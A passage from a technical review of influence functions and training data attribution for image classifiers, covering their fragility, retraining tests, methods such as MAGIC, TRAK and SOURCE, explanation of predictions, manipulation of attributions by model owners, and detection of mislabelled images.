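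Drift affects the correlation only if it differs among the 50 retrained models, because adding the same constant to every result leaves a correlation unchanged. Basu and colleagues did see high variability among their retraining results. Their model's average gradient had a norm of 20.2, compared with 15.9 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50, so the model was not unusually undertrained.

Noisy retraining results would give a low correlation even if the scores were perfect, so the experiment doesn't show whether influence functions work on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images, whose effects are easier to measure. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) started from models that satisfy the convexity assumption, examined the usual validation procedures, and concluded that the procedures may cause the observed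 fragility.

### Noise from training randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish an attribution method's errors from the noise that random starting parameters and data order add to training:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs.

A better method can shrink only the first term, because the second comes from differences between models trained with different random seeds, which no property of the data explains.

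Averaging over many runs reduces the noise slowly. Suppose removing an image changes the test loss by a tenth of the typical spread between runs. After averaging 200 runs with the image and 200 without it, the remaining noise is as large as the effect. Using the same seed for both versions of the training set helps as long as the paired runs stay close together.

Salzmann and colleagues used such pairs to measure leave-one-out effects for GPT2-small, a language model. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, 2,550 runs in total. They chose the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, so the test isn't limited to the highest-scoring examples. This was feasible because the training set had only 1,024 text sequences. The same design for a ResNet-50 would need 2,550 ImageNet training runs.

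The scores also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK were inconsistent when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes instead measuring how easily one could distinguish the distribution of outcomes with an example from the distribution without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that some training examples drastically change the distribution of outcomes without necessarily changing the mean. Such an image could make a classifier's errors less predictable even if its average effect were zero.

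### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that researchers have compared the scores with the wrong thing. They split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random start and retraining from the trained parameters.
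- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished network keeps improving when training resumes, whether or not anyone removes an image.
- The linearization error comes from using a straight-line approximation.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

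Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense. The first three mean that the formula approximates something other than a retrained model. Bae and colleagues call this other thing the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ₀, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training image xᵢ, θ₀ denotes the trained parameters, and z is the removed image. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds its linear approximation around the old output. For the usual classification loss, minimizing the first term is equivalent to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The first term therefore keeps predictions on the training images nearly unchanged, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the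 parameters close to θ₀.

Without the second term, the trained parameters are already at the minimum, even if training stopped early. The PBRF therefore excludes the kind of drift that changed the kit fox's loss by 0.679. It describes a trained network that unlearns one image but otherwise stays the same.

Bae and colleagues tested this on several networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, removing 20 random training images for each. For a ResNet-20, the influence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.09 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.02 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.81 with the PBRF. For AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the three figures were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99. The scores agreed less well with the PBRF for LeNet, where the Spearman correlation was 0.52. Across most of their networks, including some trained on all of CIFAR-10, the linearization and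 solver errors were at most a tenth the size of the other gaps.

Bae and colleagues also disagree with Basu and colleagues about depth. In a simple digit network, they found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts of the error, and widening the network reduced the linearization error. Both findings could be right, because Basu and colleagues measured correlations with retraining instead. The two groups agree that weight decay generally helps. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearization error rises sharply as more images are removed, which makes summed influence estimates less reliable for larger groups.

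Whether a close match to the PBRF is enough depends on the use. It may be enough for finding an image that a trained network relies on, and Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF also suits the search for mislabelled images. But someone who plans to delete images and train again from scratch needs to predict how the retrained model will behave, and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

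### Why predictions fade with further training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, explain why the distance between the two matters. They prove that the formula makes sense even without convexity. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible and one image's weight changes slightly, there is a nearby set of parameters where the new average gradient is zero. The formula approximates those parameters, but retraining may never reach them.

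Influence is hard to estimate because small differences between runs grow during training. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a small gap between two runs by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature in the direction of the gap. The gap shrinks when h is positive and not too large. Schioppa and colleagues found curvatures as low as about −5 in a ResNet. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step would multiply a gap in that direction by 1.5, and ten steps would multiply it by almost 58 if the curvature stayed the same. They prove an upper bound on the gap that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The gap did grow exponentially in their experiments on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on BERT, a language model, even though both runs used the same batches in the same order.

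To see how this affects the scores, they took a partly trained model and reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn. They then continued training and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the scores. For BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps and then dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

They conclude that an influence function can predict only what happens over a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to evaluate it. Pairing runs by seed also has limited benefit, because the paired runs diverge.

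### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, weakens that conclusion. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the images and every other source of randomness, so that the trained model depends only on the weights given to the training images. It aims to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data. The variance term in the error formula is then zero, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

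MAGIC computes the derivative of the final test loss with respect to each image's weight by working backwards through every training step. For plain gradient descent on the summed loss of each batch, the calculation is

score of z = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · Δₜ₊₁, with Δₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) Δₜ₊₁,

where the sum covers the steps whose batch contains z and Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. The calculation starts at the end of training, with Δ equal to the test gradient at the final parameters. At each earlier step it loads the parameters and the batch, adds that step's contribution to the scores of the images in the batch, and updates Δ. No inverse Hessian is involved.

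TracIn has almost the same formula as MAGIC but uses the test gradient at step t in place of Δₜ₊₁. It therefore ignores how a change at one step alters all the later steps, an omission that Schioppa and colleagues also criticize. MAGIC includes this effect through the factor I − ηₜHₜ, which makes gaps grow or shrink.

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, removed random sets of 500 training images (1%) and retrained with the same randomness. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the actual test losses almost exactly, whereas the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

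The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which predict the average over many training runs but were tested here on one. As the made-up example with ten important images showed, a method with an LDS near 0.25 can still put the most important images at the top of its ranking. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that a first-order estimate can predict the results of retraining a deep network when computed exactly.

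MAGIC's accuracy declines as more images are removed, and the decline is visible at 20%. Random removal is also an easy test. A random 1% has only about one chance in 10,000 of containing both images in a given pair of near-duplicates, and the effects of its helpful and harmful images largely cancel out. Removing the 500 most helpful images would change the model more, and the effect would probably be harder to predict.

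One of the method's three demanding conditions is that training must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights given to the training images changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work, though researchers have found smooth versions for ordinary vision models and for CLIP. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the images' influence during those steps.

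The range of settings that works can be narrow. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model learning arithmetic. The outcome depended on a small smoothing constant in the optimizer. With the constant at zero, some scores were infinite or undefined. At 10⁻⁶ the LDS was 0.96, and at 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

MAGIC also needs the exact training run, including the data order and enough saved states to reconstruct every step, so it doesn't work on a model downloaded without them.

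The third condition is computing time. Each test image needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the ResNet-9, this is about 15 minutes on one GPU, much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single test image. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than 100 days.

Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by using the linearity of the backward calculation. If it starts from a weighted sum of several test gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their scores. A limited number of well-chosen combinations, each paired with a forward pass, can then approximate the scores for many test images. The best combinations depend on the kind of accuracy wanted. Test images with large scores matter most for getting the sizes right overall, but every test image counts equally for LDS. Chen and colleagues therefore offer a version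 for each goal, and each beat the alternatives at its own goal on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

### Optimizers and long training runs

Engineers train most vision transformers with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step size. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that methods that also follow the training run but need less compute assume plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW. For a convolutional network on MNIST, correcting the formula raised the Spearman correlation with retraining from 0.12 to 0.51 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and from 0.53 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵.

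At a learning rate of 10⁻³, even the corrected method reached only 0.09. Larger steps make each straight-line approximation worse, and the errors accumulate until training ends. For images removed close to the end of training, the ranking within each batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that predictions hold for a limited number of steps.

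Deng and colleagues' retraining test removes an image from a single training step, while leave-one-out retraining removes it from every epoch, so their correlations aren't directly comparable with Basu and colleagues'. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each score's error that requires no retraining. For two small digit networks, it ranked the actual errors well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore use it to tell which scores to distrust.

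### Larger models

On ImageNet, the main evidence besides the ResNet-50 experiment comes from Park and colleagues, who measured LDS for ResNet-18 classifiers. TRAK gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the influence functions and other methods they tested. Their test leaves out half the training set, which has an effect that stands out from the noise, unlike removing a single image, but it requires training 500 models per dataset. It is also better evidence about the influence of broad groups of images than about whether any one of 1.2 million photographs caused a particular mistake.

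Accuracy tests on transformers have mostly used language models. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 with 1% of the data removed, so size alone doesn't prevent accurate estimates. Deng and colleagues found the smallest errors with fewer training steps and lower learning rates, and fine-tuning usually has both compared with training from scratch. Influence may therefore be easier to estimate accurately for a vision transformer that a hospital fine-tunes on its own scans than for a much smaller network trained from scratch.

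## Can influence scores explain why a vision model made a prediction?

An explanation by training examples is a counterfactual claim. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and an influence function ranks three training images highest for that prediction. This implies that the classifier would have been less sure of "zebra", or wrong, if it had been trained without those images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that leaving out one image seldom changes a model's overall behaviour much, but that some images matter more than others for a given prediction. According to the book, these images should look like the test image, but this is only partly true.

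A heat map colours each pixel of the test image by how much it contributed to the prediction, usually by measuring how the output responds when the pixel changes. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe what heat maps and lists of influential training images each leave out. A heat map may highlight a zebra's stripes, but it can't show whether the network learned about stripes from zebras or from something else. A list of training images shows the source but not which part of the image mattered. Adebayo and colleagues also found in 2018 that some heat map methods give similar maps even after the network's parameters are replaced with random numbers, so those maps can't tell us much about what the network learned.

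Bacha and George treat the attribution score as a function of the training image's pixels and compute its gradient, which gives a heat map over the training image for one prediction. Koh and Liang had derived almost the same quantity in 2017, but mainly used it to design attacks. Bacha and George fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For a training photograph containing a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They also checked their maps by masking parts of training images and retraining the model.

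They begin with a case simple enough to solve exactly. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂, and every training example except one has x₂ = 0. If the exception is the point (0, 2) and the model is a linear regression with a penalty of 1 on large weights, the model predicts 2.4 for the test point (0, 3) instead of the correct 3. All of that 2.4 comes from the second feature of the one exception, so without that example the model would predict 0. Nobody can read the contributions off a deep network like this, so the explanation has to be tested.

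### Dogs that helped a network recognise a fish

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish using the same 900 ImageNet photographs of each. One was the Inception v3 network with only its top layer trained on these photographs. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compared images pixel by pixel. Koh and Liang picked a photograph of a clownfish that both classified correctly and scored all 1,800 training images by their influence on each classifier's prediction.

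For the kernel classifier, the scores mostly reflected pixel distance. Training images far from the test photograph had almost no influence. Among the close ones, images of fish mostly helped the prediction and images of dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, the scores had much less to do with pixel distance, and the two most helpful images suggested that it had learned what clownfish look like. Surprisingly, some of the images that most helped Inception recognise the fish showed dogs.

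The influence formula for a classifier with two labels explains how a dog can help. Let y be +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, let x be an image's features and θ the weights. The score is then

(1/n) · y_test · y · σ(−y_test θ·x_test) · σ(−y θ·x) · (x_test · H⁻¹x),

where each σ term is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for that image. These probabilities are always positive, so the sign depends on the two labels and the final product. For a fish and a dog, the labels multiply to −1. The dog therefore helps if the final product is negative, which means that its features point away from the fish's once the Hessian has accounted for the other images. Roughly speaking, a very dog-like dog teaches the classifier which features count against "fish", and a clownfish has few of them. The kernel classifier has less room for this, because its measure of similarity between two images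 is never negative.

A heat map would probably miss this, since both classifiers might well highlight the same orange fish. But the example covers only one test photograph, and Koh and Liang don't report any retraining to confirm the two lists. The scores for Inception are still probably accurate, because they were computed only for the last layer, which was trained on fixed features.

### Removing the images and retraining

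The main way to test an explanation based on training examples is to remove the top-ranked images, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. Removing a group of images rather than one keeps the effect from being lost in training noise.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, ran this test at great expense. They trained 300,000 ResNet-9 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For every test image they recorded the margin, which is the classifier's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any wrong class. A negative margin means that the classifier got the image wrong. They then fitted a linear formula for each test image:

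predicted margin = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the training images i in the subset.

The weight wᵢ serves the same purpose as an influence score, but it comes from retraining the model instead of calculus. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted formula a datamodel.

For 300 random test images, they estimated how few training images each prediction depended on. They removed the training images with the largest weights (the top 10, 20, 40 and so on), retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They then added 20% to be safe. For about a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to make the classifier wrong on average. For about half, it took 250 or fewer (the paper's introduction gives a figure of under 200). Further retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300. These numbers are upper limits,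 because a better choice of images might flip a prediction with fewer removals.

The effect depended on which images were removed, not how many. Classifiers trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 still reached about 90% accuracy, while removing 250 well-chosen images, or 0.5% of the data, changed a particular prediction. The weights also predicted the size of the effect. Across removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five ways, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 for a ResNet-18 trained on 21,404 satellite images.

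Ilyas and colleagues ran the same test on three rankings that take less compute: influence functions, TracIn and distance in a pretrained network's feature space. All three did much worse than datamodels. Datamodels flipped a fifth of predictions by removing 40 training examples, while the best of the three needed over 600 removals to flip as many.

That result looks bad for influence functions, but newer related methods have closed much of the gap. TRAK, which can be derived as an influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, did about as well as datamodels when Park and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10. TRAK used 100 trained models, while the datamodels used 50,000. Yet TRAK's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel's, measured over the training images to which the datamodel gave any weight. For ordinary influence functions, the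 correlation with the datamodel's scores was 0.03. Two rankings can apparently differ a good deal and still both put enough of the important images near the top.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a method called SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and applies an influence-like formula to each. It needs several saved checkpoints (six in their experiments) and about six times as much computation as ordinary EK-FAC influence scores. For each of 100 test images that the classifier got right under all five random seeds, they removed the top-ranked training images and retrained with three seeds. On CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, removing the images SOURCE chose caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK or TracIn.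 SOURCE did not have the highest linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10, so that score and the removal test can rank methods differently.

The largest image model in these removal tests is a version of CLIP that Park and colleagues trained on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores (less than 0.5% of the data) and retrained the model ten times. The cosine similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs with the highest TracIn scores had no significant effect.

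There is less evidence for ImageNet. Park and colleagues show the training images TRAK ranks highest for two ImageNet test photographs, and these look sensible, but their flip tests used CIFAR-10. Testing whether removing the highest-ranked images would change an ImageNet classifier's prediction would take many full training runs.

All of these experiments removed helpful images to break predictions. Someone debugging a mistake usually wants to find the harmful images whose removal would correct the prediction. A method that finds the helpful images won't necessarily find the harmful ones, because they are at the other end of the ranking.

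### Showing the nearest images instead

A much simpler way to explain a prediction is to use a network to compute features for every image, then show the training images whose features are closest to the test image's. This takes one pass through the training set, without computing gradients or influence scores.

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, looked for the training images most similar to the test image. They compared images using features from a separate network trained on images without labels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method matched or beat the leading attribution methods with a fraction of the computation. They concluded that the training images that look most like the test image matter most to the prediction.

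The CLIP experiment had the opposite result. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space lowered the similarity by only 0.11, less than a third of the drop from removing the examples TRAK picked. For one test pair, the nearest training image showed a polar bear, and TRAK gave it a negative score. For another, a photograph of giraffes, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. TRAK's most helpful examples had captions containing "a couple of animals", and not all of them showed a giraffe. Since the test caption didn't mention giraffes, TRAK's selection makes more sense for a model that learns to match pictures with words.

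The two results are compatible because both the features and the task differ. Ranking training images by distance in a pretrained network's features also did poorly in Ilyas and colleagues' test, which suggests that the choice of features matters a lot. In image generators, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that the training images visually closest to an output and the ones responsible for it overlap less as the training set grows.

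Even where nearest images pass the removal test, they don't show which of them helped the classifier and which misled it, and someone investigating a mistake needs to know that. As Bae and colleagues point out, similarity has no equivalent of a negative influence score.

### Do such explanations help people?

An accurate explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to guess ages from photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but adding a heat map made no significant difference to their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the map was random.

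Examples have done somewhat better. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which attributes a classifier relied on, using artificial images whose biases the researchers controlled. People who compared images with the classifier's predictions did better than people given concept-based explanations. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) cites an earlier study in which people preferred examples to heat maps, though that preference doesn't show that examples helped them understand the model.

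*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none. A list of irrelevant training images might well have the same effect.

None of these studies showed people training images ranked by influence. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) showed people 12 training images for each test image, but chose them by feature similarity, not by influence. Everyone saw the same training images, so the study didn't measure whether they helped.

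### Why a plausible list proves little

Papers on influence functions often show a test image beside its top-ranked training images and invite the reader to agree that they look right. A sceptic can object that almost any method, even a plain search for similar images, returns plausible ones. Influence functions also often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in deep networks, so a plausible list may have little to do with what caused the prediction. Park and colleagues call such inspection "subjective and unreliable". Basu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Applications with It*, concludes that fragility limits the practical use of influence functions on large models, and studies networks' internal components instead.

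Most people who read "this image is responsible" will take it to be about a network that never saw the image. Influence scores instead closely match the proximal Bregman response function, in which a trained network unlearns the image, so this match doesn't justify the explanation as those readers understand it.

Another is to set minimum standards that don't require retraining. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three: the ranking should change when someone randomises the network's parameters, the top training image should belong to the same class as the test image, and it should share the test image's subclass even when the classifier has learned only broad classes. Bacha and George chose the cosine similarity between gradients for their method partly because it best met all three. The first standard is hard to dispute. The other two favour explanations that look sensible to a person, so they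 would count against using dog images to explain how Inception recognised a fish, even if those images really did help.

A similar problem is that highly influential images in vision models are often outliers rather than typical examples, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence*. Ranking images by cosine similarity keeps outliers from dominating the list because it ignores the size of each gradient. But an image that the model fits badly may really have a large effect on it, and then the cosine ranking is less accurate.

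The removal tests are the best reply to the sceptic because they check the causal claim directly. They support TRAK and SOURCE on small images much more than they support the original influence functions, but they provide little evidence about any list that nobody has tested.

### Altering the attributions by altering the model

So far, the person computing the scores has wanted them to be right, but a company under investigation might not. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* that a model's owner can alter its influence scores as desired by making small changes to the model.

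An earlier version, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, gives the details. The owner leaves the training data, the test set and the influence calculation alone and changes only the parameters. Starting near the honest parameters, the attack raises the score of a chosen training image and lowers the scores of all the images above it, while staying within a set distance of the honest model. Yadav and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers that used features from a ResNet-50. For each dataset they picked 50 training images and tried to move each one to first place:

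| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success | Accuracy lost at best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen image more weight in training was never enough to move it to first place. Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move. Yadav and colleagues prove that for some datasets, no logistic regression model can put a certain image among the top k.

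The attack works because many models have nearly the same accuracy but depend on different training images. Yadav and colleagues were studying payments for data, so their scores add up influence over a whole test set. An owner who wants to disguise the cause of one embarrassing prediction only has to manipulate the scores for one test image, which is probably easier. Data suppliers can cheat too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, 2024) reports that altered data inflated attribution-based payments by at least 185% in tests that included image classification.

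An auditor therefore can't rely on scores from a model that the owner supplies, even if the calculation is honest and the accuracy looks normal. Made-up scores are easier to catch. Honest scores follow a fixed formula, so an auditor who can submit enough test images can check whether the scores are consistent with one another. To catch a manipulated model, Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that the owner trained it honestly, or a check that its parameters are at a minimum of the loss. The parameter check works well for a linear classifier, which an auditor with the data could also retrain. It works less well for a deep network, because honest training also usually stops before reaching a minimum.

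### How accurate the scores need to be

To explain a prediction on a test image, influence scores need to rank the training images that most influenced it at the top. The scores' exact sizes don't matter, nor does the order of the thousands of images in the middle. To explain a mistake, the scores also need to have the right sign.

The list can contain errors if it is only used to suggest what to test. Someone who notices that the top-ranked wolves all stand in snow can test the classifier on wolves without snow, and a poor list wastes only some time. But anyone who claims that certain images caused a prediction should remove them and retrain several times. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, suggest using the result to contest a decision. If removing a small set of training examples changes the prediction, and those examples are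 mislabelled or irrelevant, there is a case for overturning it. They showed that influence functions can often find such sets for simple text classifiers.

A short list of influential images may also be incomplete. If a prediction depends on about 200 training images, the nine that fit on a screen are only a small part of that set, and removing them from the training data may not change the prediction.

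Trying five group sizes with five retrainings each takes 25 training runs to check the explanation for one photograph. That takes about a quarter of an hour with the fast ResNet-9 that Ilyas and colleagues used, and could take minutes for a hospital that trains only a last layer on fixed features. It takes much longer for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because each run means training the full network again.

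## Can influence scores find mislabelled images?

A suspected label error is much easier to check than the explanation of a prediction. A person can look at the image and decide whether the label fits, while checking a single explanation can take dozens of training runs. Influence scores are needed only to choose which images the person looks at first.

Usually, an engineer first trains a classifier on the data with the wrong labels still in it. The engineer then computes the self-influence of every training image (its estimated effect on its own loss) and sorts the images from highest to lowest. A person checks them from the top, corrects the wrong labels, and stops when the time or money runs out. The engineer then retrains the classifier on the corrected data. This procedure doesn't require trusted data or knowing in advance how many labels are wrong.

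### Why a wrong label tends to score high

*DiffInf* (2026), a study of attribute labels on photographs of faces, gives the standard explanation for why mislabelled images tend to have high self-influence scores. Near the end of training, a correctly labelled image usually has a small gradient because the classifier already fits it. A mislabelled image keeps a large gradient because fitting it would make the classifier do worse on similar images with correct labels. The self-influence formula contains this gradient twice, so the score grows with the square of the gradient's size.

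Suppose ten photographs all show cats, and look so alike that a classifier has to give them all the same probability of "cat". With one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of "cat", the best fit sets this probability p to the share of the ten photographs labelled "cat". The gradient is p − 1 for a photograph labelled "cat" and p for one labelled "dog", and the Hessian is p(1 − p). Self-influence is the squared gradient divided by the Hessian:

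| Wrong labels among the ten | Probability of "cat" | Self-influence of a wrong label | Self-influence of a right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

A single wrong label has a self-influence score 81 times as high as a right one. The gap shrinks as more labels are wrong, and once most are wrong, the right labels score higher. Self-influence therefore measures how much a label disagrees with the labels of similar images, so a high score is a sign of an error only when most of those labels are right.

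Mislabelled images are harder to find when a large network has memorised its training data. Once the network fits the wrong labels, the gradients for those images shrink towards zero and the scores depend on small differences. TracIn's earlier checkpoints can help, because networks usually fit wrong labels later than right ones.

### The original test on spam

Koh and Liang first tested the procedure on emails. They took 4,147 training emails from a spam dataset, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects every flipped label. Over 40 repeats, each with different labels flipped, checking in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or choosing emails at random.

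Logistic regression has a convex loss, as the influence formula assumes. The test shows that self-influence can identify wrong labels better than loss does, but not that this holds for deep networks.

### Scoring against a trusted validation set

Another approach is to score each training image by its effect on the loss over a validation set with reliable labels, then check the images with the most negative scores. With an iterative solver, this takes much less computation than self-influence.

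Self-influence and validation scores find different images. If a wrong label on an odd, blurred photograph affects no other prediction, the image can have high self-influence but a validation score near zero. Someone who only wants a more accurate classifier can ignore that label, but it should be corrected before the dataset is published. Validation scores also don't measure harm to predictions on kinds of images that the validation set doesn't contain.

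### Randomly changed labels

In most image experiments, researchers change some labels at random so that they know which ones are wrong. They often report an AUC, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

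In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on sets of 5,000 training images. On MNIST digits, several methods came close to an AUC of 1 with both logistic regression and a three-layer network. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-9, only TRAK did better than chance. With about 500 photographs per class, a wrong label may not stand out much from the class's natural variety. Cosine similarity between gradients, which Bacha and George chose for explaining predictions, can't find wrong labels this way because every gradient has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so every image gets the same score.

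Influence scores change between training runs, and *f-INE* argues that averaging them over several runs can hide important differences between images. Suppose removing one image always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but removing the first image is more likely to help someone who retrains once, while removing the second helps more if they train many models and keep the best.

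To score an image in a single training run, f-INE does the following:

1. After each epoch, compute the average dot product between the target image's gradient and the gradients of a random batch. Do this once with the scored image added to the batch and once without it. For self-influence, the scored image is also the target.
2. Subtract the same quantity for a second model trained alongside, which removes trends that the two models share.
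3. After all the epochs, find the threshold that best separates the "with" values from the "without" values, and record the two error rates, α and β.
4. Compute the score μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

If both error rates are 50%, the two sets of values are indistinguishable and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2, the same as for two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart.

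When 20% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were changed, f-INE found about as many of the errors as TracIn, even though f-INE accounts for randomness in training and TracIn doesn't. On MNIST, with a one-hidden-layer network, the share of errors f-INE found was on average 4% higher than for influence functions and 14% higher than for TRAK. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, it was 14% higher than for influence functions and 10% higher than for TRAK. f-INE's results also varied less between training runs.

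The best method varies between experiments. TRAK was the only method to beat chance on CIFAR-10 in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, but it did worse than TracIn in the f-INE experiments. *Integrated Influence* (2025) found similar AUCs for all the methods it compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with its own method slightly ahead. The number of training images, the number of models that TRAK averages over and the choice of checkpoints probably matter as much as the method.

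The test closest to full ImageNet is in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025). They took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, about 4% of the usual training set, and changed 10% of the labels. The best AUC for finding the changed labels was 0.68 for a ResNet-18 and 0.84 for a vision transformer. These figures may be slightly too low, because some of ImageNet's original labels are also wrong and flagging those counts as a mistake.

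### Errors that people make

Randomly changed labels are easier to find than most human errors. A program that picks labels at random may call a cat a truck, while a person is more likely to call it a dog and to make the same mistake on similar photographs. Some images also have no clear right answer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* ranked the MNIST training images, with their original labels, by self-influence and checked the top 20 by hand. Sixteen were wrong or ambiguous, such as a "3" that looked more like an 8 and a "7" that could have been a 4 or a 9. Precision (the share of flagged images that are truly bad) was at most 80%, and lower if ambiguous digits don't count as errors.

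Yang and colleagues tested larger sets of human errors. CIFAR-10N has the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from three crowd workers for each image. One version uses the majority vote, one uses the first worker's label and one uses the worst of the three. CIFAR-100N has labels collected in the same way for 100 classes. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on each version, removed the 5% of training images that each method rated most harmful, and retrained five times. These are the test accuracies in percent:

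| Dataset | Wrong labels | Nothing removed | Dot-product ensemble | Self-influence without a Hessian | EK-FAC with a validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 91.62 | 92.26 | 92.03 | 91.76 |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17% | 90.25 | 91.28 | 90.43 | 90.47 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 40% | 85.66 | 86.50 | 86.00 | 83.25 |
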